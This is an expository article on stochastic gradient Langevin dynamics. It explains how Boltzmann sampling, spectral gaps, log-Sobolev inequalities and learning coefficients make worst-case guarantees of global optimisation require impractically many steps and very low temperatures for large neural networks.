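# Why Langevin-type guarantees of global optimisation weaken for large neural networks

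## Noisy gradient descent and the distribution it settles into

Langevin dynamics minimises a function by following its gradient downhill while adding random noise. The equation comes from physics, where it describes a particle moving under a force while the molecules of a liquid collide with it. In machine learning, the function is a model's training loss, and the noise helps the parameters escape poor solutions. Under fairly mild conditions, the distribution of the parameters settles into a known one, the Boltzmann distribution. If the noise is weak, this distribution puts almost all its mass on parameters whose loss is close to the lowest possible. Several theorems use this fact to guarantee that noisy gradient methods get near the global minimum of functions with many local minima. However, for a loss with as many parameters as a large neural network has, the number of steps these guarantees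 require can exceed what any computer could carry out.

### Gradient descent with added noise

Training a neural network means choosing d real numbers, the parameters w, so that the average error over n training examples is small. Writing f(w, z) for the error on a single example z, the training loss is F(w) = (1/n) Σ f(w, zᵢ). Gradient descent starts from some initial parameters W(0) and repeats

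W(k+1) = W(k) − η∇F(W(k)),

where the step size η is a small positive number. If F is convex (bowl-shaped), the procedure can come to rest only at a global minimum. Neural network losses are not convex. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe them as rugged in parts, with abundant saddle points and possibly regions that trap the parameters for a long time. Gradient descent halts wherever the gradient vanishes, and the gradient at a point carries no information about lower valleys elsewhere. Take a loss in one dimension with a valley of depth 0.3 on the left, a valley of depth 0.2 on the right and a ridge between them. Started on the left of the ridge with a small step size, gradient descent ends at 0.3.

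Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds a random kick to every step. In the form that Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, analyse, the update is

W(k+1) = W(k) − η g(k) + √(2η/β) ξ(k).

The vector g(k) estimates the gradient and is correct on average. It is usually computed from a small random batch of examples (a minibatch). The entries of the vector ξ(k) are d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The constant β is the inverse temperature, so a large β means little noise.

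The square root has a purpose. Over k steps the gradient moves add up in proportion to kη, while the variances of the independent kicks add up to 2kη/β in each coordinate. Both totals depend on the steps only through the elapsed time t = kη. One can therefore shrink η and raise k at a fixed t, and the path approaches a continuous limit, the Langevin equation

dW = −∇F(W) dt + √(2/β) dB,

in which B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose displacement over a time t has variance t in each coordinate.

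### Why the stationary distribution is exp(−βF)

Picture a very large number of independent runs of the Langevin equation in one dimension, and let p(w) be the density of runs at the point w. Two currents pass through each point. The gradient carries runs along at velocity −F′(w), which makes a current of −F′(w)p(w). The noise spreads runs from crowded places to emptier ones, which makes a current of −(1/β)p′(w). The density stops changing when the two cancel:

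F′(w)p(w) + (1/β)p′(w) = 0.

Dividing by p(w) gives (log p)′ = −βF′, so p(w) = exp(−βF(w))/Z, where the constant Z makes the total probability one. This is the Boltzmann, or Gibbs, distribution, written π from here on. It exists only if F rises fast enough far from the origin for Z to be finite.

In d dimensions the density obeys the Fokker–Planck equation, ∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇F) + (1/β)Δp, and substituting exp(−βF) makes the right-hand side zero. So a population of runs that has the Boltzmann distribution keeps it. To see that other populations move towards it, Vempala and Wibisono (2019), in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, follow the relative entropy D(p‖π) = ∫ p log(p/π), which is zero when p equals π and positive otherwise. Along the Langevin equation it falls at the rate

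dD/dt = −(1/β) I(p‖π), with I(p‖π) = ∫ p ‖∇ log(p/π)‖².

The quantity I, the relative Fisher information, is never negative, so the relative entropy can only go down.

If the two valleys of the loss have the same shape, the Boltzmann distribution favours the deeper one by a factor of exp(0.1β), which is about 1.1 at β = 1, 10 at β = 23 and 22,000 at β = 100. The height of the ridge does not affect this ratio, but it strongly affects how long the population takes to reach it.

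Even with exact gradients, SGLD with a fixed step size settles into a distribution slightly different from π. Vempala and Wibisono work this out for the quadratic loss F(w) = aw²/2. The Boltzmann distribution is then a Gaussian with variance 1/(βa), while the discrete updates settle into a Gaussian with variance 1/(βa(1 − ηa/2)). At ηa = 0.1 this variance is about 5 per cent too large, and at ηa = 2 or more the updates never settle. In d dimensions the error, measured as relative entropy, is proportional to d and roughly to η², so a larger model needs a smaller step for the same accuracy.

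### The spectral gap and two inequalities

The speed at which the population approaches π is easiest to see if we reduce the landscape to two states, the shallow valley A and the deep valley B. At each step, a run in A crosses to B with probability 0.01, and a run in B crosses back with probability 0.001. In the long run, 10/11 of the runs are in B. If all of them start in A, the share in A after k steps is 1/11 + (10/11)·0.989ᵏ. The difference from the long-run share is multiplied by 0.989 = 1 − 0.01 − 0.001 at every step, so it halves about every 63 steps. One minus this factor, 0.011, is the spectral gap of the chain. If both crossing probabilities are a thousand times smaller, the long-run shares stay the same, but the gap falls to 0.000011 and the halving time rises to about 63,000 steps.

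Langevin dynamics has infinitely many possible differences from π, each dying out at its own pace, and the spectral gap λ measures the slowest. Raginsky and colleagues define it as the smallest value that the ratio

∫ ‖∇g‖² dπ / ∫ g² dπ

can take over smooth functions g whose mean under π is zero (they then take the worst case over training sets). For such functions the denominator is the variance, so λ is the smallest ratio of mean squared gradient to variance. The noise smooths out steep differences quickly and gentle ones slowly, which is why a small ratio means slow decay. Suppose two valleys hold half the mass of π each, and let g be −1 in one and +1 in the other. Its variance is close to 1. Its gradient is zero except on the ridge, and if g climbs with slope 2 across a strip that holds a millionth of the mass, the numerator is four millionths. The spectral gap can be no larger than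 that.

With the Langevin equation written as above, the slowest-decaying difference from π shrinks like exp(−λt/β). The division by β is needed because λ is defined from π alone and doesn't account for the equation's time scale. For example, the quadratic loss aw²/2 has λ = βa, so the decay rate is a at every temperature.

The Poincaré inequality is the definition of λ rearranged. It states that for every smooth g

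Var_π(g) ≤ (1/λ) ∫ ‖∇g‖² dπ.

It makes the chi-square divergence ∫ (p/π − 1)² dπ, another measure of the difference between p and π, shrink at least as fast as exp(−2λt/β). The decay is exponential, but the starting value can be exponentially large in d. Vempala and Wibisono show that, from a reasonable Gaussian start, the logarithm of the divergence falls linearly at first and exponentially only later, and this slow beginning multiplies the time needed by a factor of d.

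The log-Sobolev inequality is stronger and avoids that cost. With a constant α > 0, it requires for every density p that

D(p‖π) ≤ (1/2α) I(p‖π).

Putting this into the formula for dD/dt gives dD/dt ≤ −(2α/β)D, so the relative entropy at time t is at most exp(−2αt/β) times its initial value. From the same kind of Gaussian start, that initial value grows only about linearly with d. The log-Sobolev inequality implies the Poincaré inequality with the same constant, so the best α is never larger than λ. If the curvature of F is at least a in every direction, then α is at least βa and the relative entropy decays at a rate of at least 2a, regardless of the number of parameters. A log-Sobolev inequality still holds after any bounded change to such a loss, even one that makes it non-convex, although the constant may be far smaller.

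The mixing time is how long the distribution of W(t) takes to come within a fixed distance of π, for example until no event's probabilities under the two differ by more than 1/4. The hitting time is how long a single run takes to enter a chosen set, such as the parameters with loss within ε of the minimum. The two times can differ enormously. If A and B were equally deep and runs crossed with probability one in a million per step each way, a run starting in either valley would reach the lowest loss at once, but any imbalance in how runs were split between the valleys would take about 350,000 steps to halve. Finding one good set of parameters requires only a short hitting time, whereas the spectral gap and the two inequalities bound the mixing time.

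### Injected noise and minibatch noise

SGLD has two sources of randomness, injected noise and minibatch noise. The injected noise √(2η/β)ξ(k) has the same strength at every point and in every direction (isotropic). Minibatch noise is the error in g(k), which arises because a batch of S examples gives a slightly different gradient from the full training set. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basis of most neural network training, has only minibatch noise.

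The derivation of exp(−βF) does not carry over to SGD. For small steps, Huang and Deng write SGD as dW = −∇F dt + √(η/S) C(W)^(1/2) dB, where C(w) is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. If C were the identity matrix everywhere, this would be the Langevin equation with β = 2S/η. But C changes from point to point and is much larger in some directions, often those in which the loss curves most. Drift and diffusion then need not cancel at each point, so the density can stop changing while probability keeps circulating through the parameter space. Physicists call this a non-equilibrium steady state. Researchers also dispute whether the noise is Gaussian, and *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) lists several studies that found heavier tails.

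*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) compares the effects of different kinds of noise on deep linear networks, which compose matrices without any nonlinearity between them. It reports where the strongest component of such a network ends up when the network learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" matrix. With clean labels, SGD ended exactly on the teacher's value. Isotropic Gaussian noise left a spread around that value, and Gaussian noise shaped like minibatch noise left a smaller spread. SGD probably ended exactly on the value because once the network fits every example perfectly, every minibatch gradient is zero and the noise vanishes. With random errors in the labels, SGD's distribution looked approximately Boltzmann at the end of the run, though the paper suggests that it would eventually shrink to a point in this case too.

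In each SGLD step, the injected noise has variance 2η/β per coordinate and the minibatch noise has variance η²σ², where σ² is the variance of the gradient estimate. The ratio of minibatch to injected noise variance is ηβσ²/2. At η = 0.001 and σ² = 1, this ratio is 0.05 for β = 100 but 5 for β = 10,000. Injected noise dominates as the step size η goes to zero, but lower temperatures (larger β) require smaller steps for this.

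### Results for infinite time

Mathematicians studied the Langevin equation as an optimiser long before deep learning. In *Laplace's Method Revisited*, Hwang (1980) characterised the probability distribution over global minima that the Boltzmann distribution approaches as the temperature falls to zero. When the set of global minima is a union of smooth surfaces of different dimensions, and the loss is regular enough, this limit is concentrated on the surfaces of highest dimension. According to *Simulated Annealing Type Algorithms for Multivariate Optimization*, Grenander and, separately, Geman and Hwang first proposed running the equation with slowly fading noise, for image processing.

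Chiang, Hwang and Sheu (1987), in *Diffusion for Global Optimization in R^n*, proved that this works if the noise fades slowly enough. The squared noise coefficient, 2/β in the notation used here, has to fall like C/log t, with C above a threshold that depends only on the loss. The probability of being near a global minimum then tends to one. Gelfand and Mitter (1990), in *Recursive stochastic algorithms for global optimization in IRd* (journal version 1991), extended the result to discrete steps with noisy gradients. In a companion report, *Metropolis-type Annealing Algorithms for Global Optimization in IRd* (1990), they restate it with a k-th step of size A/k and injected noise of variance B/(k log log k), where B/A is above the same threshold. The first k steps add up to a time of only about A log k, so the cooling is very slow. Going from a million steps to a trillion raises β by about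 26 per cent. Both theorems concern the limit of infinite time and don't give the number of steps needed for a given accuracy.

*Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) introduced minibatches to Langevin dynamics and gave SGLD its name. The method was designed to sample from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution over parameters that combines a prior with the data. Apart from the prior, this is a Boltzmann distribution with β = n, if F is the average negative log-likelihood. Welling and Teh shrank the step size so that the injected noise would come to dominate, and argued that the parameters then converge to samples from the posterior. In their simplest demonstration, a model with two parameters and two posterior peaks, SGLD recovered both peaks accurately from 100 data points. This took 10,000 passes over the data with a batch size of one, or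 a million updates.

If β and η stay fixed, as in the finite-time analyses that followed, SGLD never converges to a minimiser. At best, it comes close to π and produces parameters whose loss is typical of π. A guarantee for a finite run therefore has to establish how large β must be for the average loss under π to come within ε of the minimum. It also has to establish how many steps SGLD needs at that β to get close to π, since the loss after k steps can differ from the average under π if the run has not settled.

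## How cold the noise must be for the loss to be near its minimum

Even if we could draw an exact sample from the Boltzmann distribution π immediately, its loss would still be above the minimum, because the noise keeps pushing the parameters uphill. In the simplest case this excess loss is proportional to d/β, where d is the number of parameters, so a model with a thousand times as many parameters needs a β a thousand times larger to keep the same excess loss.

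### The quadratic case

Take the loss F(w) = (M/2)‖w‖², whose minimum is zero. Here exp(−βF) is a product of d Gaussian densities, one for each parameter, and each has variance 1/(βM). A single parameter therefore adds (M/2) · 1/(βM) = 1/(2β) to the loss on average, and the mean excess loss is

E[F] = d/(2β).

The curvature M cancels out of the mean excess loss because a steeper bowl holds the parameters closer to the minimum, but each unit of distance raises the loss more. The result is the same if the curvature differs between directions. A mean excess of ε requires β = d/(2ε), so for ε = 0.01, β must be 50,000 for a model with 1,000 parameters and 50 million for a model with 1,000,000 parameters.

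Drawing many samples and keeping the best hardly helps, because the excess loss varies little between samples. Its standard deviation is √(2/d) times its mean, which is 4.5 per cent at d = 1,000 and 0.14 per cent at d = 1,000,000. At d = 1,000, the probability that a sample has less than half the average excess is below 10⁻⁴¹. Samples rarely land near the minimum, even though the density of π is highest there, because almost no volume lies near it. In 1,000 dimensions, shrinking the radius of a ball by a tenth leaves about 10⁻⁴⁶ of its volume.

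If the gradient variance is 1 and β = 50 million, the step size would also have to be below 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the injected noise to exceed the minibatch noise.

### The general bound

Raginsky and colleagues prove a similar law for non-convex losses that meet two conditions. The loss must be M-smooth, which means that the gradient changes by at most M times the distance between two points. It must also be dissipative: for some constants m > 0 and b ≥ 0, every w satisfies

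⟨w, ∇F(w)⟩ ≥ m‖w‖² − b.

Far from the origin, the gradient then pulls the parameters back. Within a distance of √(b/m) from the origin, the loss may have any number of local minima. Writing F* for the lowest loss, their Proposition 3.4 states that for β ≥ 2/m

E[F] − F* ≤ (d/2β) log( (eM/m)(bβ/d + 1) ).

The proof uses the differential entropy h, the average of −log p, which measures how widely a density p is spread. For the Boltzmann density p = exp(−βF)/Z, we have −log p = βF + log Z. Taking the average under π and rearranging gives

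E[F] = (h − log Z)/β.

It remains to bound h from above and log Z from below.

For the entropy, dissipativity limits how far the parameters spread. Along the Langevin equation, the mean of ‖W‖² changes at the rate −2E⟨W, ∇F(W)⟩ + 2d/β, which is at most −2mE‖W‖² + 2b + 2d/β. Under π this rate is zero, so E‖W‖² is at most (b + d/β)/m. Among all densities with a given mean of ‖W‖², a Gaussian has the largest entropy, and therefore

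h ≤ (d/2) log( 2πe(b + d/β)/(md) ).

For the normalising constant Z, let w* be a global minimiser. The gradient vanishes there, and smoothness then keeps F(w) below the bowl F* + (M/2)‖w − w*‖² everywhere. Replacing F by this bowl can only make the integral of exp(−βF) smaller. The bowl's integral is Gaussian, as in Laplace's method for approximating integrals, and gives

log Z ≥ −βF* + (d/2) log( 2π/(Mβ) ).

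Substituting both inequalities into the formula for E[F] gives the bound. For the quadratic loss, m = M and b = 0, so the logarithm equals 1 and the bound is exact. Otherwise the logarithm exceeds 1, so the same guarantee requires a larger β. With M/m = 10 and b = 1, the bound guarantees a mean excess of at most 0.01 once β reaches about 473d, compared with 50d for the quadratic loss.

A better proof could not remove the factor d/ε for all such losses. In *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2019) construct a smooth loss, strongly convex outside a ball, for which β must be of order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors, before a sample has a fair chance of an excess below ε. In the same paper, they pack exponentially many small balls into a region of radius R and put the global minimum in one of them. A simplified version shows why β must grow with d. Suppose the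 loss is constant in the region except in one ball of radius R/3, where it is lower by 0.1. The ball fills a fraction 3⁻ᵈ of the region, so it holds most of the region's probability only if 0.1β exceeds d log 3. For d = 1,000, β must be above about 11,000.

### Narrow and wide minima

The same competition between volume and depth arises between two ordinary valleys. Let the global minimum be narrow, with curvature ra in every direction, and let a local minimum higher by h have the smaller curvature a (from here on h is this height, no longer the entropy). Treating both valleys as quadratic, the integral of exp(−βF) is (2π/(βra))^(d/2) over the narrow valley and exp(−βh)(2π/(βa))^(d/2) over the wide one. The ratio of narrow to wide is

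exp(βh) · r^(−d/2),

so the narrow valley holds more mass only if βh > (d/2) log r.

With d = 1,000, r = 4 and h = 0.1, the narrow valley is half as wide as the wide one in each direction, so its volume is smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. It holds more than half of the mass only when β exceeds about 6,930. At β = 5,000, it holds only about 10⁻⁸⁴ of the mass. Its share rises abruptly near the threshold, from about 4 per cent at β = 6,900 to about 95 per cent at β = 6,960. With a million parameters and the same r and h, the threshold is 6.93 million.

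At β = 5,000, the excess loss is about 0.2, because nearly all samples lie in the wide valley. The valley's floor is 0.1 above the global minimum, and noise adds another 0.1, as given by the quadratic formula d/(2β). The factor M/m in the general bound has to allow for this kind of extra loss, because the global minimum can have curvature as high as M while the surrounding landscape rises only about as fast as m requires.

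The threshold depends only on the directions in which the valleys' widths differ, so the number of parameters alone doesn't determine it. If the curvatures differ by a factor of 4 in ten directions and agree in the other 990, the condition for the narrow valley is only βh > 5 log 4, which means β above 69 when h = 0.1.

### Degenerate minima and the learning coefficient

The quadratic formula assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum, which is often untrue for neural networks. If two neurons have the same incoming weights, for example, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so raising one outgoing weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. Similarly, a ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs, so if it never activates on the data, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the loss. *From Global to Local*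 (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists many such degeneracies.

A flat direction adds nothing to the excess loss, and a direction in which the loss rises like w⁴ adds 1/(4β), half the quadratic amount. Something must still keep the parameters from drifting along flat directions. If a weight-decay penalty proportional to ‖w‖² does this and counts as part of F, each flat direction again adds 1/(2β) to F, but this increase comes entirely from the penalty rather than the error on the data.

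Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which extends Bayesian statistics to models with degenerate minima, summarises all such cases in one exponent. Let V(s) be the volume of parameters near a minimum whose excess loss is at most s. If the loss is analytic (equal to its power series near each point), then for small s

V(s) ≈ c · s^ℓ · (log 1/s)^(q−1).

The exponent ℓ is the local learning coefficient, which most authors write as λ, the symbol used here for the spectral gap. The whole number q is called the multiplicity. At a regular minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, the region of low loss is an ellipsoid with volume proportional to s^(d/2), so ℓ = d/2 and q = 1. In general ℓ is at most d/2. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and has to learn to output zero. Its loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², which vanishes on both axes. The learning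 coefficient at the origin is 1/2, compared with 1 for a regular minimum with two parameters.

The mean excess loss follows from the volume law. The Boltzmann distribution gives excess loss s the weight exp(−βs), and the integral of this weight over the volume, ∫ exp(−βs) dV(s), is proportional to β^(−ℓ)(log β)^(q−1) for large β. Minus the derivative of its logarithm with respect to β is the mean excess loss, which to leading order is

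ℓ/β.

So ℓ replaces d/2, and the β needed for an excess of ε falls from d/(2ε) to about ℓ/ε.

Degeneracy also affects which minimum has the most probability near it. In regular models every minimum has the same coefficient, d/2, and only the curvatures differ, but in singular models the coefficients can differ too. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes how the resulting trade-off depends on the amount of data. With few examples, a minimum with a small coefficient can have more probability near it despite a higher loss, while with many examples the minimum with the lower loss has more. Raising β shifts the balance in the same way. Ignoring constant factors, a minimum whose loss is lower by 0.01 but whose coefficient is larger by 10 has more probability near it only if 0.01β exceeds 10 log β, which requires β above about 9,100.

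Among minima with exactly equal loss, the probability ends up concentrated on those with the smallest coefficient. Hwang's zero-temperature result for smooth surfaces of minima is a simple case, since the surface of highest dimension has the most flat directions. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) extends the analysis to the motion of SGLD and finds that it is pulled towards the more singular parts of the set of minima, more strongly as it approaches them. The theory requires analytic losses, so it does not directly cover ReLU networks.

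### Measured learning coefficients

Computing a learning coefficient exactly requires resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that is intractable for most networks. According to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), exact values are known for some mixture models, three-layer perceptrons, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks, among others. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for an upper bound on the coefficient for three-layer networks with analytic activation functions.

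The correction can be large for deep linear networks. A network with ten layers of width 1,000 has 10 million parameters, so d/2 is 5 million. If the target matrix has rank 100, a formula Miki Aoyagi proved in 2024 gives ℓ = 317,750 at the most degenerate minima. Using ℓ in place of d/2 lowers the β required for an excess loss of 0.01 from 500 million to about 32 million, which is still large.

For other networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by using the law ℓ/β in reverse. They start SGLD at the trained parameters w*, add a penalty (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² that keeps it nearby, and record the average loss along the run. The estimate is

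ℓ̂ = β × (average loss along the run − loss at w*).

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes the result as an effective parameter count that takes degeneracy into account. Watanabe proved in 2013 that such an estimate is unbiased in the limit of infinite data if β is proportional to n/log n, w* is a local minimum and the samples really come from the Boltzmann distribution near it. (In this literature the distribution is usually written with exp(−nβF), so its nβ is the β used here.)

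Whether SGLD delivers such samples is uncertain. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks with known coefficients and up to about 100 million parameters. They ran each sampler for 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90 per cent. Every sampler could get the average right at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where it did so. A variant that rescales the step for each parameter (RMSProp preconditioning) was accurate over a wider range. In a separate test on networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate minima, while the preconditioned version overestimated it at less degenerate ones. They could recognise a good step size in these networks because they knew the true coefficients. In a small language model, where the true coefficient was unknown, they found that plain SGLD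 with too large a step could return plausible but inaccurate values without any obvious warning.

Urdshals and colleagues applied the preconditioned method to Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used β = 30 and four runs of 100 or 200 steps each. Their estimates were in the hundreds, whereas d/2 for the largest model is about 3.5 billion. They describe these values as unrealistic and a reason for caution.

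By the formula for ℓ̂, an estimate of 100 at β = 30 means that the average loss along the run was 3.3 above that of the trained model. Urdshals and colleagues set the largest tolerable loss increase from compression at 0.5, so the runs had left the region of nearly minimal loss that defines the coefficient. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so at β = 30 an estimate above about 325 would require sampled models that predict text worse than uniform guessing. The estimator would therefore be unlikely to return a value in the millions even if the true coefficient were that large.

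A larger β would keep the samples closer to the minimum, but *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) puts the bias at about 1/log β, so raising β from 30 to a million reduces it only by a factor of four. The colder sampler also moves less, which makes its estimates noisier. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) points out that the trained parameters of a language model are probably not at a local minimum. If SGLD finds lower losses nearby, the estimate can be negative. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) discusses this problem for networks that solve differential equations.

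Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal such errors. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), five repeated estimates for the smallest language model varied by less than 5 per cent at each of three stages of training. All five used the same settings, so they would share any bias those settings cause.

Comparisons within one model are better supported. Urdshals and colleagues measured how coarsely they could round Pythia's weights before the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of rounding levels needed rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² of at least 0.98). The fit would be just as good if every estimate were a thousand times larger, so it supports the relative changes in the estimates but not their size. Both quantities also tend to rise during training, which accounts for some of the agreement. *Understanding AI from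 the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that changes in the estimates coincide with known stages in the development of transformers, but that nobody has yet used the estimates to predict one.

The β that a large network needs therefore remains uncertain by many orders of magnitude. For the largest Pythia model and an excess loss of 0.01, the regular formula d/(2ε) gives a β of about 350 billion. If the coefficient were the same fraction of d/2 as in the deep linear example, β would be about 22 billion. If the coefficient were really 300, β would be only 30,000.

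## The 2017 theorem and its worst-case number of steps

The choice of β determines how good a sample from the Boltzmann distribution is, but SGLD must also get close to that distribution in a finite number of steps. Raginsky and colleagues bounded this number in 2017 for a broad class of non-convex losses. Their bound depends on the spectral gap λ, and the lower bound on λ they could prove for the whole class is exponentially small in β + d.

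### What the theorem assumes

The error f(w, z) on an example z must never be negative, and five further conditions must hold:

- Size at the origin: f(0, z) ≤ A and ‖∇f(0, z)‖ ≤ B for every example z.
- Smoothness: f(w, z) is M-smooth in w, with the same M for every z.
- Dissipativity: f(w, z) is dissipative in w, with the same m and b for every z.
- Bounded gradient noise: the estimate g(w) is correct on average, and E‖g(w) − ∇F(w)‖² ≤ 2δ(M²‖w‖² + B²) for some δ between 0 and 1.
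- Initialisation: the starting density p₀ is bounded and positive everywhere, and κ = log ∫ exp(‖w‖²) p₀(w) dw is finite.

A minibatch of S examples, drawn at random with replacement, has δ = 1/S, and the full gradient has δ = 0. A Gaussian start meets the last condition if its variance s² in each coordinate is below 1/2. Then κ = −(d/2) log(1 − 2s²), which grows in proportion to d, although the theorem treats κ as a constant. In *Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization*, Naldi, Rando and colleagues (2026) point out that initialisation constants can hide a dependence on d in this way, and they avoid it by making the starting variance proportional to 1/d.

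Dissipativity looks like the most restrictive condition, but weight decay can supply it. Suppose the gradient of the original error is never longer than L, and we add the penalty (γ/2)‖w‖². Then

⟨w, ∇f(w, z)⟩ ≥ γ‖w‖² − L‖w‖ ≥ (γ/2)‖w‖² − L²/(2γ),

because L‖w‖ is at most (γ/2)‖w‖² + L²/(2γ). So the penalised error is dissipative with m = γ/2 and b = L²/(2γ). For L = 1 and γ = 0.01, this gives m = 0.005 and b = 50, and the local minima may lie anywhere within a distance of 100 from the origin. The theorem then concerns the minimum of the penalised loss, which generally differs from that of the original one. Chau and Rásonyi (2020), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Non-Convex Learning*, mention another way to get dissipativity. If all global minimisers lie in a bounded region, one can redefine the loss as quadratic far outside that region without moving them.

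### Three parts of the excess loss

The theorem bounds the loss on new data as well as on the training set. Write F_pop(w) for the population loss, the average error on new examples from the same source as the training data, and F*_pop for its minimum. Let Ŵ be a sample from the Boltzmann distribution π of the training loss F. The expected excess population loss of SGLD after k steps is then the sum of three parts:

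- the sampling error, E F_pop(W(k)) − E F_pop(Ŵ);
- the generalisation error of a Boltzmann sample, E F_pop(Ŵ) − E F(Ŵ);
- the sample's own excess, E F(Ŵ) − F*_pop.

Only the sampling error depends on the algorithm. The sample's own excess loss follows the d/β law, because the lowest training loss is on average no higher than F*_pop. A guarantee for the training loss alone doesn't require a bound on the generalisation error.

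To bound the sampling error, Raginsky and colleagues first compare SGLD with the Langevin equation and then compare the Langevin equation with π. They measure both differences in the Wasserstein distance W₂, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance within pairs when each run from one population is paired with a run from the other. The average losses of two populations differ by at most (Mσ + B)W₂, where σ² is the larger of their mean values of ‖w‖².

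### How closely SGLD follows the Langevin equation

SGLD uses one gradient estimate for a whole time interval of length η, whereas the Langevin equation adjusts its direction continuously. We can therefore view SGLD as a diffusion whose drift stays constant between updates. Both processes have the same injected noise, so a formula known as Girsanov's theorem gives the relative entropy between their paths. It equals β/4 times the squared difference between the two drifts, averaged over runs and added up over time. The drifts differ because the parameters move during a step and because the gradient estimates are noisy. At time t = kη, the relative entropy D between the two distributions satisfies

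D ≤ (C₀βδ + C₁η) t,

where C₀ and C₁ depend polynomially on the constants, β and d.

Bolley and Villani had proved an inequality that turns relative entropy into Wasserstein distance. When D is small, the distance it gives is proportional to the fourth root of D. The inequality applies only to distributions with light tails, and Raginsky and colleagues could bound the tails of the Langevin equation only by an expression that grows with t. For t ≥ 1 they obtain

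W₂ ≤ (c₀δ^(1/4) + c₁η^(1/4)) t.

Earlier bounds on the effect of finite steps grew like ηeᵗ. The time needed is proportional to 1/λ, so such a bound would have put one exponential inside another. Linear growth is much better but still requires many steps. Suppose c₁ = 1, we use full gradients, and the Langevin equation needs a time of t = 10⁶. To keep the distance below 0.01, η must be 10⁻³², and covering the time then takes 10³⁸ steps.

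### How long the Langevin equation takes

Along the Langevin equation, the relative entropy to π decays at least as fast as exp(−2αt/β), where α is the log-Sobolev constant. Raginsky and colleagues show that

1/α ≤ (2m² + 8M²)/(m²Mβ) + (1/λ)(6M(d + β)/m + 2).

When the gap is small, α is therefore smaller than λ by at most a factor of roughly 6M(d + β)/m. Their proof uses second derivatives of the loss, whose existence the smoothness condition does not guarantee. Naldi and colleagues repaired the proof by approximating the loss with smoother functions.

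The log-Sobolev inequality also implies W₂ ≤ √(2D/α), where D is now the relative entropy to π. The distance to π thus shrinks like exp(−αt/β), so a time of

t = (β/α) log(1/τ)

reduces the bound on it by a factor of τ. Raginsky and colleagues write ε for this factor. It is a tuning parameter of the proof and differs from the excess loss, which is why it has its own symbol here.

The starting distance has little effect on t. For a fixed κ, the bound on the initial relative entropy grows linearly with β and at most linearly with d, and t grows only logarithmically with that bound. A small gap increases t much more, because t is inversely proportional to α.

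### Why a Boltzmann sample generalises

Suppose that replacing one training example with a new one hardly changes a Boltzmann sample's average error on any given example. Then whether an example was in the training set has little effect on that error, so the sample's average errors on training data and on new data must be close.

The replacement changes F(w) by (f(w, z′) − f(w, z))/n. It therefore multiplies the density of π, apart from normalisation, by

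exp( −(β/n)(f(w, z′) − f(w, z)) ).

The logarithm of this factor has a gradient of order β/n, so the relative Fisher information between the old and new distributions is of order β²/n². By the log-Sobolev inequality, their relative entropy is of order β²/(αn²), and their Wasserstein distance is then of order β/(αn). The gradients of f also grow with ‖w‖, whose mean square under π is at most (b + d/β)/m. With this growth included, and with 1/α replaced by its bound in terms of λ, the generalisation error is at most of order

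(β + d)²/(λn).

A small gap therefore increases the number of training examples needed as well as the number of steps. To bring this term below an excess loss of ε, n must be of order (β + d)²/(λε). The term disappears if SGLD uses each example only once, because each gradient is then an estimate of the gradient of F_pop itself.

### The bound and the number of steps

Together, the three parts give

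E F_pop(W(k)) − F*_pop ≤ Õ( (β(β + d)²/λ)(δ^(1/4) log(1/τ) + τ) + (β + d)²/(λn) + (d/β) log(β + 1) ).

The notation Õ hides logarithmic factors and the constants from the assumptions, and λ stands for the smallest gap over all possible training sets. The bound holds for β ≥ 1 and β ≥ 2/m and for small enough τ, if the step size is at most (τ/log(1/τ))⁴ and the number of steps is at least of order

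(β(β + d)/(λτ⁴)) log⁵(1/τ).

This step count grows like 1/(λ⁵ε⁴), times powers of β and d, when τ is chosen to give an excess loss of ε. The bound on the excess loss contains τ multiplied by β(β + d)²/λ, so τ must be of order ελ/(β(β + d)²). Substituting this value into the step count multiplies its explicit factor of 1/λ by a further 1/λ⁴. For λ = 0.001, this raises the factor from 1,000 to 10¹⁵.

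The bound also multiplies the gradient noise term by 1/λ. This term contains the fourth root of δ, so δ has to shrink like (λε)⁴. Since δ = 1/S, the minibatch size S has to grow like 1/(λε)⁴. For λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, this is 10²⁰ examples, even without the factors that involve β and d. No training set is that large, so computing the full gradient at every step would take less computation. Because of the fourth root, increasing the minibatch from one example to 100 divides the noise term by only 3.2.

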